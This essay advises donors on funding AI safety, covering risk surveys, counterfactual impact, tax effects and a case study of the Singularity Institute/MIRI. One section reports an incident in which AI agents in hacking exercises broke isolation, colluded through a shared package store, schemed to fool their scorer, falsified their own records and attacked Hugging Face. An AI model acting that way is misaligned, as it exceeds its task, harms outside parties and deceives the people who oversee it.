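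Studies also use "catastrophic" for very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the paper's examples of catastrophic outcomes included a loss of $100 billion, which is less than some hurricanes have cost.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, so a critic might suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has a good answer. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

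But if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same figure as those who have studied it, then studying it has little effect on the figure. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone predict how governments would respond to a dangerous one. The researchers closest to the most powerful systems are also probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less.

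Smaller samples are even harder to interpret. When Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university put the risk at 60–80%, others said it was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a number.

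Estimates that agree are not always independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Such models learn from text that discusses these same polls, so a 10% answer from them probably adds no evidence. People read the polls too, so their estimates may not be independent either. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

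Nobody has a scored record of forecasting human extinction, as weather forecasters have for rain. If it rains on about 100 of the 1,000 days for which they gave a 10% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Waiting won't provide a similar record for extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance that humanity avoids extinction from AI by 2100 at 99.62%, and the median specialist put it at 97%. Survival would therefore be only 1.03 times as likely if the superforecasters were right, so it would give almost no evidence about which group was right.

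A low estimate can also include the effect of the work that donors are asked to fund. Some members of the institute's 2026 panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. A reader of Hanania's essay similarly said that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will restrict the technology. Someone who says 1% for this reason may think the danger would be much higher if nobody prepared for it.

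AI Impacts calls its results rough estimates that need closer analysis, and I think that is about right. They are good evidence against the claim that people who understand AI see no danger in it, but they only weakly support any particular probability. The estimates do make it harder to dismiss the danger itself as a Pascal's mugging, since even the sceptical group's 0.12% is about 1 in 800.

### Warnings from inside the companies

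In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies whether AI will follow human intentions, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from today's models low. He was worried about later systems, and said researchers had no plan for them and were not clearly on track to find one.

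Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and that the bigger danger is a few companies controlling what people read and hear. Both are well informed, and their disagreement leaves a donor about as uncertain as the surveys did.

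### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack gave people something to examine besides opinions. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this account:

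1. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that had received one started looking for a way to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.
2. On 8 July, one agent started using the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.
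3. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they believed that the scoring system would also read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way.
4. They organised large joint projects to fool the scoring system. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest.
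5. They also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.
6. On 11 July, agents began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 took part. Activity fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong singled out one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to join.

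This is strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably control their current systems. The isolation failed, hundreds of agents knowingly exceeded their task, and some tampered with the records people would need to investigate. No human told them to cooperate or to attack an outside company. Anyone whose confidence depended on AI systems staying within their instructions, or on separate systems being unable to conspire, should now be less confident.

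The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had set them to hacking. They also wrongly treated a check as something they had to defeat, when OpenAI had never added it and the flags they already had would probably have been enough. To end human civilisation, an AI system would have to keep itself running while people tried to stop it, gain resources and overcome every serious defence. The events in July did not test whether present systems could do that.

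The evidence also has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records.

People whose estimates start far apart can accept all these facts and remain far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attack is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% should then raise it to about 0.9%, and someone who put it at 5% should raise it to about 14%. The second estimate is still about 15 times the first. People can also dispute the factor of three. If attacks like this are just as common in worlds where developers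 go on to fix the problem, perhaps because the attacks alarm them, this one should not change anyone's estimate.

### How much the disagreement matters to a donor

Imagine a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.3% and a worried specialist who puts it at 5%. Both are illustrations, although the sceptic is close to the superforecasters' median. If AI safety work removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases, a gift is worth about 17 times as much to the specialist (5 ÷ 0.3). The table shows what each would conclude about the cost of saving one of the 8 billion people now alive:

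| Share of the risk that $1bn removes | Sceptic at 0.3% | Specialist at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,200 | $250 |
| 0.1% | $42,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.01% | $420,000 | $25,000 |

Giving to AI safety is better than giving to a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if you are a sceptic who thinks the work is very effective, but not if you are a specialist who thinks it achieves little. The cost differs by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows, and by far less between the columns.

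The two might not agree on which row applies. A sceptic may think the risk is low because AI companies will solve the problem for commercial reasons, in which case donations would remove a smaller share of the risk.

A donor who can't tell whether to believe the specialist or the sceptic can average their estimates. Equal weights give 2.65%, about half the specialist's figure. At that level, AI safety just beats the $5,000 charity if $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk. Even a donor who gives the specialist a weight of only 10% should use about 0.8%, well over twice the sceptic's figure. Because high estimates pull an average up strongly, a donor should give weight to one only if reasons support it.

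Doubt about whether the work helps can matter as much as the whole gap between the sceptic's and the specialist's estimates. If the specialist puts the danger at 5% but is only 53% confident that a gift lowers the risk rather than raising it by the same amount, the gift is worth 6%, or about a seventeenth, of what it would be if they were certain it helped.

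## What an extra donation changes

The costs per life in the earlier tables are based on the assumption that a gift pays for work nobody else would have funded, but often someone else would have. A donor should therefore look at the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. If a donor gives a research group $150,000 to hire an engineer whose salary a foundation would otherwise have paid, the group has the same staff either way, and the foundation has $150,000 left over.

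### When one gift replaces another

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs $1 million and a large funder has decided to cover whatever other donors don't. If someone gives the group $10,000, the funder gives $990,000. The group's budget stays the same, and the donor has in effect given $10,000 to the funder. How much good the donation does then depends on how the funder uses that money. It can still do good if the funder has another strong project waiting.

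If a share *f* of each donated dollar replaces money another funder would have given, the gift achieves (1 − *f*)*v* + *fw* per dollar, where *v* is the good a dollar does at the chosen group and *w* is the good it does wherever the funder spends it instead. With *f* at 80% and *w* at half of *v*, the gift achieves 60% of what the donor expected. If the funder never spends the money, the gift achieves 20%. In that case, the group's work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 12.5 in 100 billion for each $1,000, instead of 2.5, to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

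Large funders may well leave money unspent for a while. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, says in its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to give out because there are so few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be roughly $17 million to $33 million per person per year.

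Gifts can also attract other money. An Open Philanthropy employee once learned from a blog post that a planned overview of AI safety research needed funds. The project had raised about $10,000 by then, and Open Philanthropy decided to recommend another $5,000. The blog post prompted that decision, not the earlier gifts, but a donor who backs an unknown project early and explains why in public can have the same effect.

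### Room for more funding

An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it can use before the extra money achieves much less. An organisation that has done good work may not have any. *Our grantmaking process*, a grantmaking fund's statement of its method, says that the fund looks at how a group might use additional funding, and not solely at the cost-effectiveness of its existing work.

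Balsa Research, a small American group that works on shipping law, publishes clearer figures than most organisations. In their December appeal, *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi and Chen (2026) say that Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year. With $250,000, it could carry on mostly as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could grow about as fast as they think is realistic over twelve months, mainly by hiring two analysts and someone to draft legislation. It would mostly save anything beyond that for later.

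Balsa also found that a group cannot always buy what it lacks. Balsa gave about $60,000 to two teams of academics and has so far seen no meaningful results. Economics students good enough to publish in top journals had plenty of other options, so one more source of funding hardly influenced them.

In AI safety, the amount of good work waiting for money has varied from year to year. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found more than the fund could support in 2025. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, admitted that a staff shortage had limited the organisation's grants. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

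These accounts are consistent if the field has often lacked people who can start and judge projects more than it has lacked money. A $1,000 gift does little to relieve a shortage of people to start projects or of people to judge them. Coefficient is now looking for both. According to Astral Codex Ten, Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. In an earlier recruitment notice, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient's AI policy team wrote that it needed to hire "a lot more staff" to fill the most important gaps.

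Some groups that can use more money accept only large gifts. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026.

### When large funders have said no

A donor who looks for projects without a rich backer risks adverse selection, because better-informed funders may have already rejected the projects that are still seeking money. Suppose half of all projects are good, and a large funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then only one in five of the projects it rejects is good.

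The funder's refusal is weaker evidence that a project is bad if the funder could not have supported it anyway. The table keeps the same numbers but assumes that some projects, both good and bad, are of a kind the funder cannot support.

| Share of projects the funder cannot support | Chance that a refused project is good |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 50% |

So a small donor has to find out why the large funders declined to give. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an old appeal for a volunteer-friendly research programme, drew a comment from someone who put the chance that funders had declined "for some good reason" at more than 30%. The commenter asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. A former participant replied that MATS, a better-funded research fellowship, could not have replaced it for them. The camp survived, and in July 2026 it was raising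 money for its twelfth edition. This shows that some donors disagreed with the funders, but it doesn't show who was right.

Capable people sometimes go unfunded because of the law. Open Philanthropy warned applicants to one of its programmes that its awards "may be limited by law or policy". The effect is much stronger in China, where independent AI safety work has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The country has 539 billionaires, but its charity law requires charities to accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Many capable people there may go unfunded for this reason, but a foreign donor can't easily help them, since a rule that keeps out domestic philanthropists may keep out foreign ones too.

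Reputation and politics are another reason some work is underfunded. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025) that Good Ventures, the source of more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. He guessed that the excluded groups could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He also estimated that they faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round where he was a recommender. The fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, instead of the planned $5 million to $15 million, and still left gaps.

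These funding gaps can close. Todd expected donors to cover the most pressing ones within a couple of years, and Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor who relies on a 2025 list of exclusions may therefore give to work that is no longer short of money.

Lack of time is the hardest reason for a funder's refusal to detect. Zvi says he spent far more than the required hours on his two latest rounds and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. A rushed refusal is weaker evidence against an organisation than one made after a long investigation. A donor can ask an organisation which funders turned it down, what they said, and whether the donor may check with them.

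### Whether to stop funding research

A 2026 post urged donors to stop funding AI safety research and fund political advocacy instead, arguing that research groups had plenty of money while most large funders could not or would not pay for lobbying. Its examples of well-funded groups included FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had secured more than $30 million, and MATS, which had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) nonprofit in AI safety spent $310,000.

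The post also counted 158 Coefficient grants made in 2025 and found only three for policy work. A commenter pointed out that this was an undercount, because the grants of more than $1 million alone included ones to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but said that the search was mainly for 501(c)(4) groups and that all of these seemed to be 501(c)(3)s.

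That correction undermines the claim that Coefficient neglects policy, but not the narrower claim about lobbying groups, which most private foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes cannot significantly support. Another commenter disagreed with the author about which groups lack money. He said that Palisade Research and both branches of PauseAI, which campaign as 501(c)(3)s, were also short of money because most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction. He was not sure this would still be true a year later.

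The lobbying figures exaggerate the imbalance too, because they compare a whole industry with one group. They also predate most of Anthropic's large gifts to Public First Action.

Another argument for advocacy in the post is that companies can ignore a safety method that slows them down unless a law requires them all to use it. The post cites the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to "countries of concern". The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

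But a law can only require tests and safeguards that somebody has developed, so research and advocacy depend on each other. Governments can also undo a political success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the EU's AI Act among the gains of people who worked quietly inside government. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law.

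#### What kind of politics to fund

The American elections of November 2026 have changed what lobbying might achieve. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

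Money could make those votes harder to win. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that if new donors put large sums into the few existing advocacy groups, they will provoke opponents and may drive politicians away from the subject. His example is a draft law by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law but overridden many other state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety lobby, ran advertisements attacking Trahan for it. Leicht liked the draft, though he admits it was probably never going to pass. He fears that other politicians who might have offered a compromise have now learned not to. Donors to that lobby were funding one side of a tactical dispute within AI safety, perhaps without knowing it.

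Leicht's remedy is to build more groups, with different politics. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), garrison also favours funding groups on the right, but is less worried about partisanship. The post argues that politicians gain support by adopting a popular policy, and that the policy doesn't lose support as a result. It notes that Trump gave way on his unpopular tariffs under intensely partisan criticism. A few such examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that refusing to fund partisan groups isn't automatically the safe choice.

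Gifts to candidates are even more disputed. One adviser to political donors estimated that these gifts do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The post against research cites this figure, which its author had not verified. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to federal candidates, the law limits the amounts, and donors' names can become public.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) makes the most urgent appeal for campaigning among ordinary people. Vael Gates, founder of the campaign group Humans in Control, says large funders have left grassroots groups very short of money, whatever their tax status. Gates writes that money would help if it came within weeks, and that groups that are always short of it can become too cautious to act when they get an opportunity. The groups themselves supplied most of the summaries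 in the appeal, and nobody has independently verified their claims, but a donor can use it as a list of groups to investigate.

There is good evidence that political groups have had less institutional money than research groups, but much less evidence that the next dollar does more good at a political group. A group can be short of money because funders are timid or because its campaigns don't work.

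### The tax example

Giving to a lobbying group also costs an American donor the tax deduction. The post against research gives the example of someone with an income of $5 million who is considering a $1 million cash gift to a 501(c)(3):

1. From 2026, the first 0.5% of a donor's income given to charity earns no deduction. For this donor, that is $25,000.
2. The other $975,000 is deductible.
3. The deduction saves her at most 35 cents of federal tax per dollar, or $341,250.
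4. The gift therefore costs her $658,750.

The US tax code gives the same result. Section 170 contains the 0.5% floor, and Section 68 produces the 35% figure indirectly, by reducing the deductions of people in the top bracket, where the rate is 37%, by 2/37. The saving is therefore $975,000 × 35/37 × 0.37, or $341,250.

For the same personal cost, she could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. The research charity would receive $1 million, so the lobbying group has to do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar (1,000,000 ÷ 658,750) for her to prefer it. The ratio is higher in states that also give a deduction. Many employees of AI companies will be giving shares, and this calculation doesn't cover those gifts, where capital gains tax changes the answer.

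A smaller gift may save no tax even if it goes to a 501(c)(3). An engineer who earns $3 million, itemises and gives $15,000 would get no deduction if she makes no other gifts, because $15,000 does not exceed the floor. From 2026, Americans who don't itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a married couple, and the floor does not apply to them. Many people who give a few hundred dollars will therefore still save some tax by choosing a 501(c)(3).

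### Forecasting the difference a gift makes

In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate directly what difference donations would make. It took 18 proposals seeking money at the end of July and used its tool to estimate how likely each was to succeed by the end of 2028 if it received nothing, part of its request or the full request. A project succeeded if its new work led named outsiders to take a publicly documented action that required significant resources, so passing citations did not count.

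A careful donor picks promising projects, so the projects she funds will succeed more often than others even if her money makes no difference. To isolate the gift's effect, FutureSearch compared two forecasts for the same project, one with the gift and one without. The forecast without the gift allowed for the chance that other donors would step in.

The table shows five of the 18. The last column divides the gain by the size of the request.

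| Proposal and outcome | Full request | Chance without the gift | Chance with the full request | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1m | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 points |
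| Transluce: two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |
| Timaeus: two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its research methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |

ControlAI had the largest total gain of the 18, at 31 points, and Timaeus tied for the smallest, at 3. ControlAI's room for more funding seems to shrink quickly. The first $250,000 is forecast to raise its chance by 15 points, and the next $750,000 by only 16.

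The gains should not be read as a ranking of impact, because a parliamentarian's signature and a laboratory's use of a safety tool are different achievements, and nobody knows how far either lowers the risk of extinction. The requests also differ in size, so AI Safety Camp has a third of ControlAI's total gain but more than six times ControlAI's gain per dollar. The gains also depend heavily on the thresholds FutureSearch chose. If a group is nearly certain to collect 150 signatures and very unlikely to collect 400, money may hardly change its chance of reaching either number, but could greatly change its chance of reaching 250. Campaigners can also ask for signatures directly, while a research group has to wait for others to find its work useful.

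The forecasts are hard to check. By 2029 we will know whether ControlAI reached its target with the money it received, but not what would have happened with a different amount. The forecaster read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and contacted none of the applicants. The person who presented the results works for FutureSearch, which benefits if donors find such forecasts useful, although it published these for free and advised donors to investigate further before giving. The forecasts are most useful as a prompt to consider what would happen to each group's plans without the gift.

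### Giving now or waiting

The effect of a gift also depends on when the donor makes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor can give $1,000 now or invest it at 7% and give $1,070 in a year. Waiting is better only if a dollar next year does more than about 93% as much good as a dollar today (1 ÷ 1.07). If new donors fund the best projects in the meantime and halve the value of an extra dollar, the $1,070 will do as much good as $535 today. If there is also a 20% chance that the gift will come too late to affect the important decisions about AI, that figure falls to $428. To justify waiting, the donor would then have to learn enough during the year to find a project about 2.3 times as good.

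There are reasons to expect both changes. allAfrica's *Could Donated AI Wealth Plug SA's HIV Spending Gap?* reports that Anthropic's staff will be able to sell many more shares from spring 2027, and that OpenAI is expected to list its shares next year. If the promised money arrives but grantmakers can't spend it quickly, small projects could stay short of money for longer than you'd expect from the totals.

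The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months in November and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode urging listeners to move into AI safety work, Rodriguez says the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, but allows that there may be more time.

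A donor who believes this should give soon and favour work that produces results quickly. A course for undergraduates may produce good researchers in 2030, which would be too late. Gates supports urgent giving but notes that moving money and turning it into results both take time. A donor who expects decades of gradual change has much more reason to wait and learn.

The fortunes that fund AI safety also depend on the AI boom. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. The wealth of AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation is tied to AI, and Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's is too, so several large funders could have to cut their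 grants at once. In an invented example where AI safety groups receive $100 million a year, $90 million of it from AI fortunes, an 80% cut in those donors' giving would leave the groups with $28 million.

If AI shares crashed, someone who had kept savings elsewhere could rescue good teams very cheaply. Another of Chen's commenters doubted that this would matter much, because a crash might mean that AI was advancing more slowly and the danger was less urgent. Chen mostly agreed, but pointed out that if a government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's AI, Anthropic's shareholders would be poorer and the danger would remain.

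The risk of a crash is therefore a reason for donors with ordinary savings to keep a little in reserve. For donors who hold AI shares and plan to give away the proceeds, it is a reason to sell some of the shares early. One reader of Todd's post sold $200,000 more OpenAI stock than planned, to have money ready to donate quickly.

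## A worked case: the Singularity Institute, now MIRI

The best-documented example of outsiders assessing an AI safety organisation is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its early aim was to develop "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that is far more intelligent than people and has goals that fit reasonably well with what humans want. From 2010, donors and critics argued in public about whether it deserved money, and its staff replied at length. Enough time has passed to check much of what both sides said.

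### Doubts among donors in 2010

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think giving to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. In the comments, he worried that the arguments he kept hearing for existential risk charities would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. He had more trust in projects expected to produce a tangible result within a few years, because the people running them find out sooner when they are wrong.

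Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong who was already giving money to the institute, raised other doubts on the forum that year. He could follow many of its arguments individually, but he couldn't tell whether the case as a whole had a sound basis. The estimates seemed to support one another, and no outsider had reviewed them. He also asked why people who knew the ideas well, such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not alarmed enough to back the institute publicly.

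Yudkowsky answered that much of the evidence was in essays he had already published, and asked others to find the links. Kruel was also reluctant to give all his donations to one charity. Yudkowsky replied that a donor should discount each charity's claims by the probability that they are true, then give everything to whichever does the most expected good per extra dollar. That is sound advice for a small donor, but it assumes that the donor can estimate the probability, which Kruel said he couldn't do. He wanted the institute to publish its own estimates and show how it had reached them. Another supporter, writing as Rain, expected the institute to fail but had chosen it by elimination, because nobody else seemed to be working on the problem without a commercial motive.

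Yudkowsky's manner also drew criticism. He wrote that anyone who hadn't read enough to see that the novelist Charles Stross "isn't in our league" would naturally not trust the institute. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong member argued that some of Yudkowsky's claims looked like a bid for status and put people off working on existential risk, so that giving to the institute did more harm than good. The member was guessing how readers would react. In February 2014, one of the critics from 2010 added a note to an old post saying that its criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it then was.

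### What the tax filings could show

Another LessWrong reader had never donated to the institute, although he had pledged to pay for someone to attend its short course on rationality. In a 2011 post, *SIAI* (the institute's initials), he worked through its federal tax returns for 2002 to 2009. Half were on Form 990, the annual return that most US nonprofits must make public, and half were on a shorter version for small organisations.

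He checked each year's closing balance against its income and spending, and found two errors. The first, in 2004, was less than five dollars. In the second, the institute reported starting 2006 with $95,105, when the previous return implied $165,284. The gap of $70,179 was close to the $72,000 of programme costs listed elsewhere in the 2005 return, so he concluded that the institute had left most of those costs out of one part of the form. Later balances fitted this explanation, so the money wasn't missing.

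He had also assumed that the institute lost money, but the filings showed a surplus in every year except 2008. He had expected many small donors, but in 2007 three men gave $323,000 between them: the technology investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). If a few such people had stopped giving, the institute would have had to shrink, because its reserves would not have covered a year's spending. In 2009 it reported that $118,803 had been stolen, and it was trying to recover the money through the courts.

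He decided to give more than he had pledged. He thought the institute managed its money carefully, and he was impressed that its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, had grown and begun to pay for itself. The returns suggest that the institute mostly lived within its means, though his description of its spending as highly efficient is hard to reconcile with the theft. He acknowledged that he couldn't judge from the returns whether the research was any good, and listed what he still wanted to know, including what the institute would do first with more money and how donors could ever verify the value of its core research.

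Even the figures sometimes needed explaining. The 2009 tax return listed Yudkowsky's salary as $95,000, which looked like a pay rise. Yudkowsky said the payroll company had mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary in 2009.

GiveWell (2011) got some of the missing answers by interviewing the institute's staff in February of that year. The staff said that a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but that the groundwork and the team were not ready. They gave rough salaries for four full-time employees, which add up to about $226,000 a year, and said that a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. GiveWell concluded that the institute was not yet asking to be recommended to new donors. By January 2012, according to Karnofsky, the institute's representatives had said that they could now use more money but had shown no interest in explaining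 how.

### Three objections to the institute's ideas

In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Dario Amodei and Cari Tuna were among those who commented on a draft, though he noted that this didn't mean they agreed with it. He began with the institute's ideas.

His first objection was that an AI built to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance that switching the AI on would lead to disaster above 90%. Cryptographers have published proofs of a system's security that later turned out to be wrong or to define security badly. People usually discover such mistakes through trial and error, but the institute's plan allowed for only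 one trial.

Second, he thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and leaves the driver to decide what to do. He described the difference in two steps:

1. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the data they have.
2. A tool then shows people the result and explains it, while an agent carries out the action.

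Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so, and that people should by default expect the same of advanced AI. He thought people could inspect a very capable tool's reasoning without fearing that it was misleading them. They could also use it to help design a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

His third objection was that the institute's work mattered only if AI jumped suddenly from narrow programs to a machine better than people at everything. If specialised programs changed the world first, research done in 2012 might be useless by the time anyone needed it. He compared some of this work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

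He concluded that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction. If it did, he thought it would increase the risk, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents.

Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about tools. He said that a program that recommends plans is much more complicated than it sounds, because someone has to specify what counts as a good explanation. If the program is designed to make the user's beliefs accurate, it may recommend plans that are easy to describe over plans that are good. If it is designed to make the user happy with the result, it may recommend something false. People might also be unable to check its advice. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to trust that the protein would fold into the right shape.

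He also denied that most software waits for permission. A car's stability control brakes without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a person would be too slow. He thought the world needed specialists who could judge which designs were safe, for both tools and agents.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director a few months earlier, agreed that Friendly AI would be very hard to build but thought that not trying would be worse. He argued that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He denied that the institute was betting on one theory or on a sudden jump. It wanted a team of experts who could tell which research would stay relevant as AI developed.

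Karnofsky answered that a broader mission made the institute harder to justify. Donors can check whether a group with a narrow task delivers the specific results it promises. A group that aims to reduce AI risk in general gives them much less to check, so they need stronger evidence that its people are exceptionally good.

### Tests of the organisation

Karnofsky said he had to give a lot of weight to the institute's general competence, because it was not repeating activities that had worked before. He also warned that people tend to picture the successful organisations they have heard of when they estimate what a new one will achieve. The table summarises his tests and Muehlhauser's replies.

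| What Karnofsky looked for | What he found | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear arguments | No clear answer to his main objections, despite a huge amount of writing | Partly true, and clear writing takes time and money |
| Impressive endorsements | No public statement from its famous supporters that backed its specific views | It had not tried very hard to get them |
| Achievements that outsiders can recognise | Too few for such large ambitions, and no clear measures of progress | Commercial products would distract it, and 30-year forecasts give slow feedback |
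| Evidence of its staff's superior rationality | None that he found compelling | Staff had often overestimated their own rationality |
| Activities that match the goal | More blogging, training and outreach than research | It first had to find money and mathematicians |
| Control of its money | A theft equal to 22% of the year's budget | It now had fewer accounts, and more people checked them |

The famous supporters were Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky had heard both speak at the institute's conference, and suspected that they disagreed with it about the danger. His point applies to any list of backers, because people can give money to an organisation without agreeing with its main claim.

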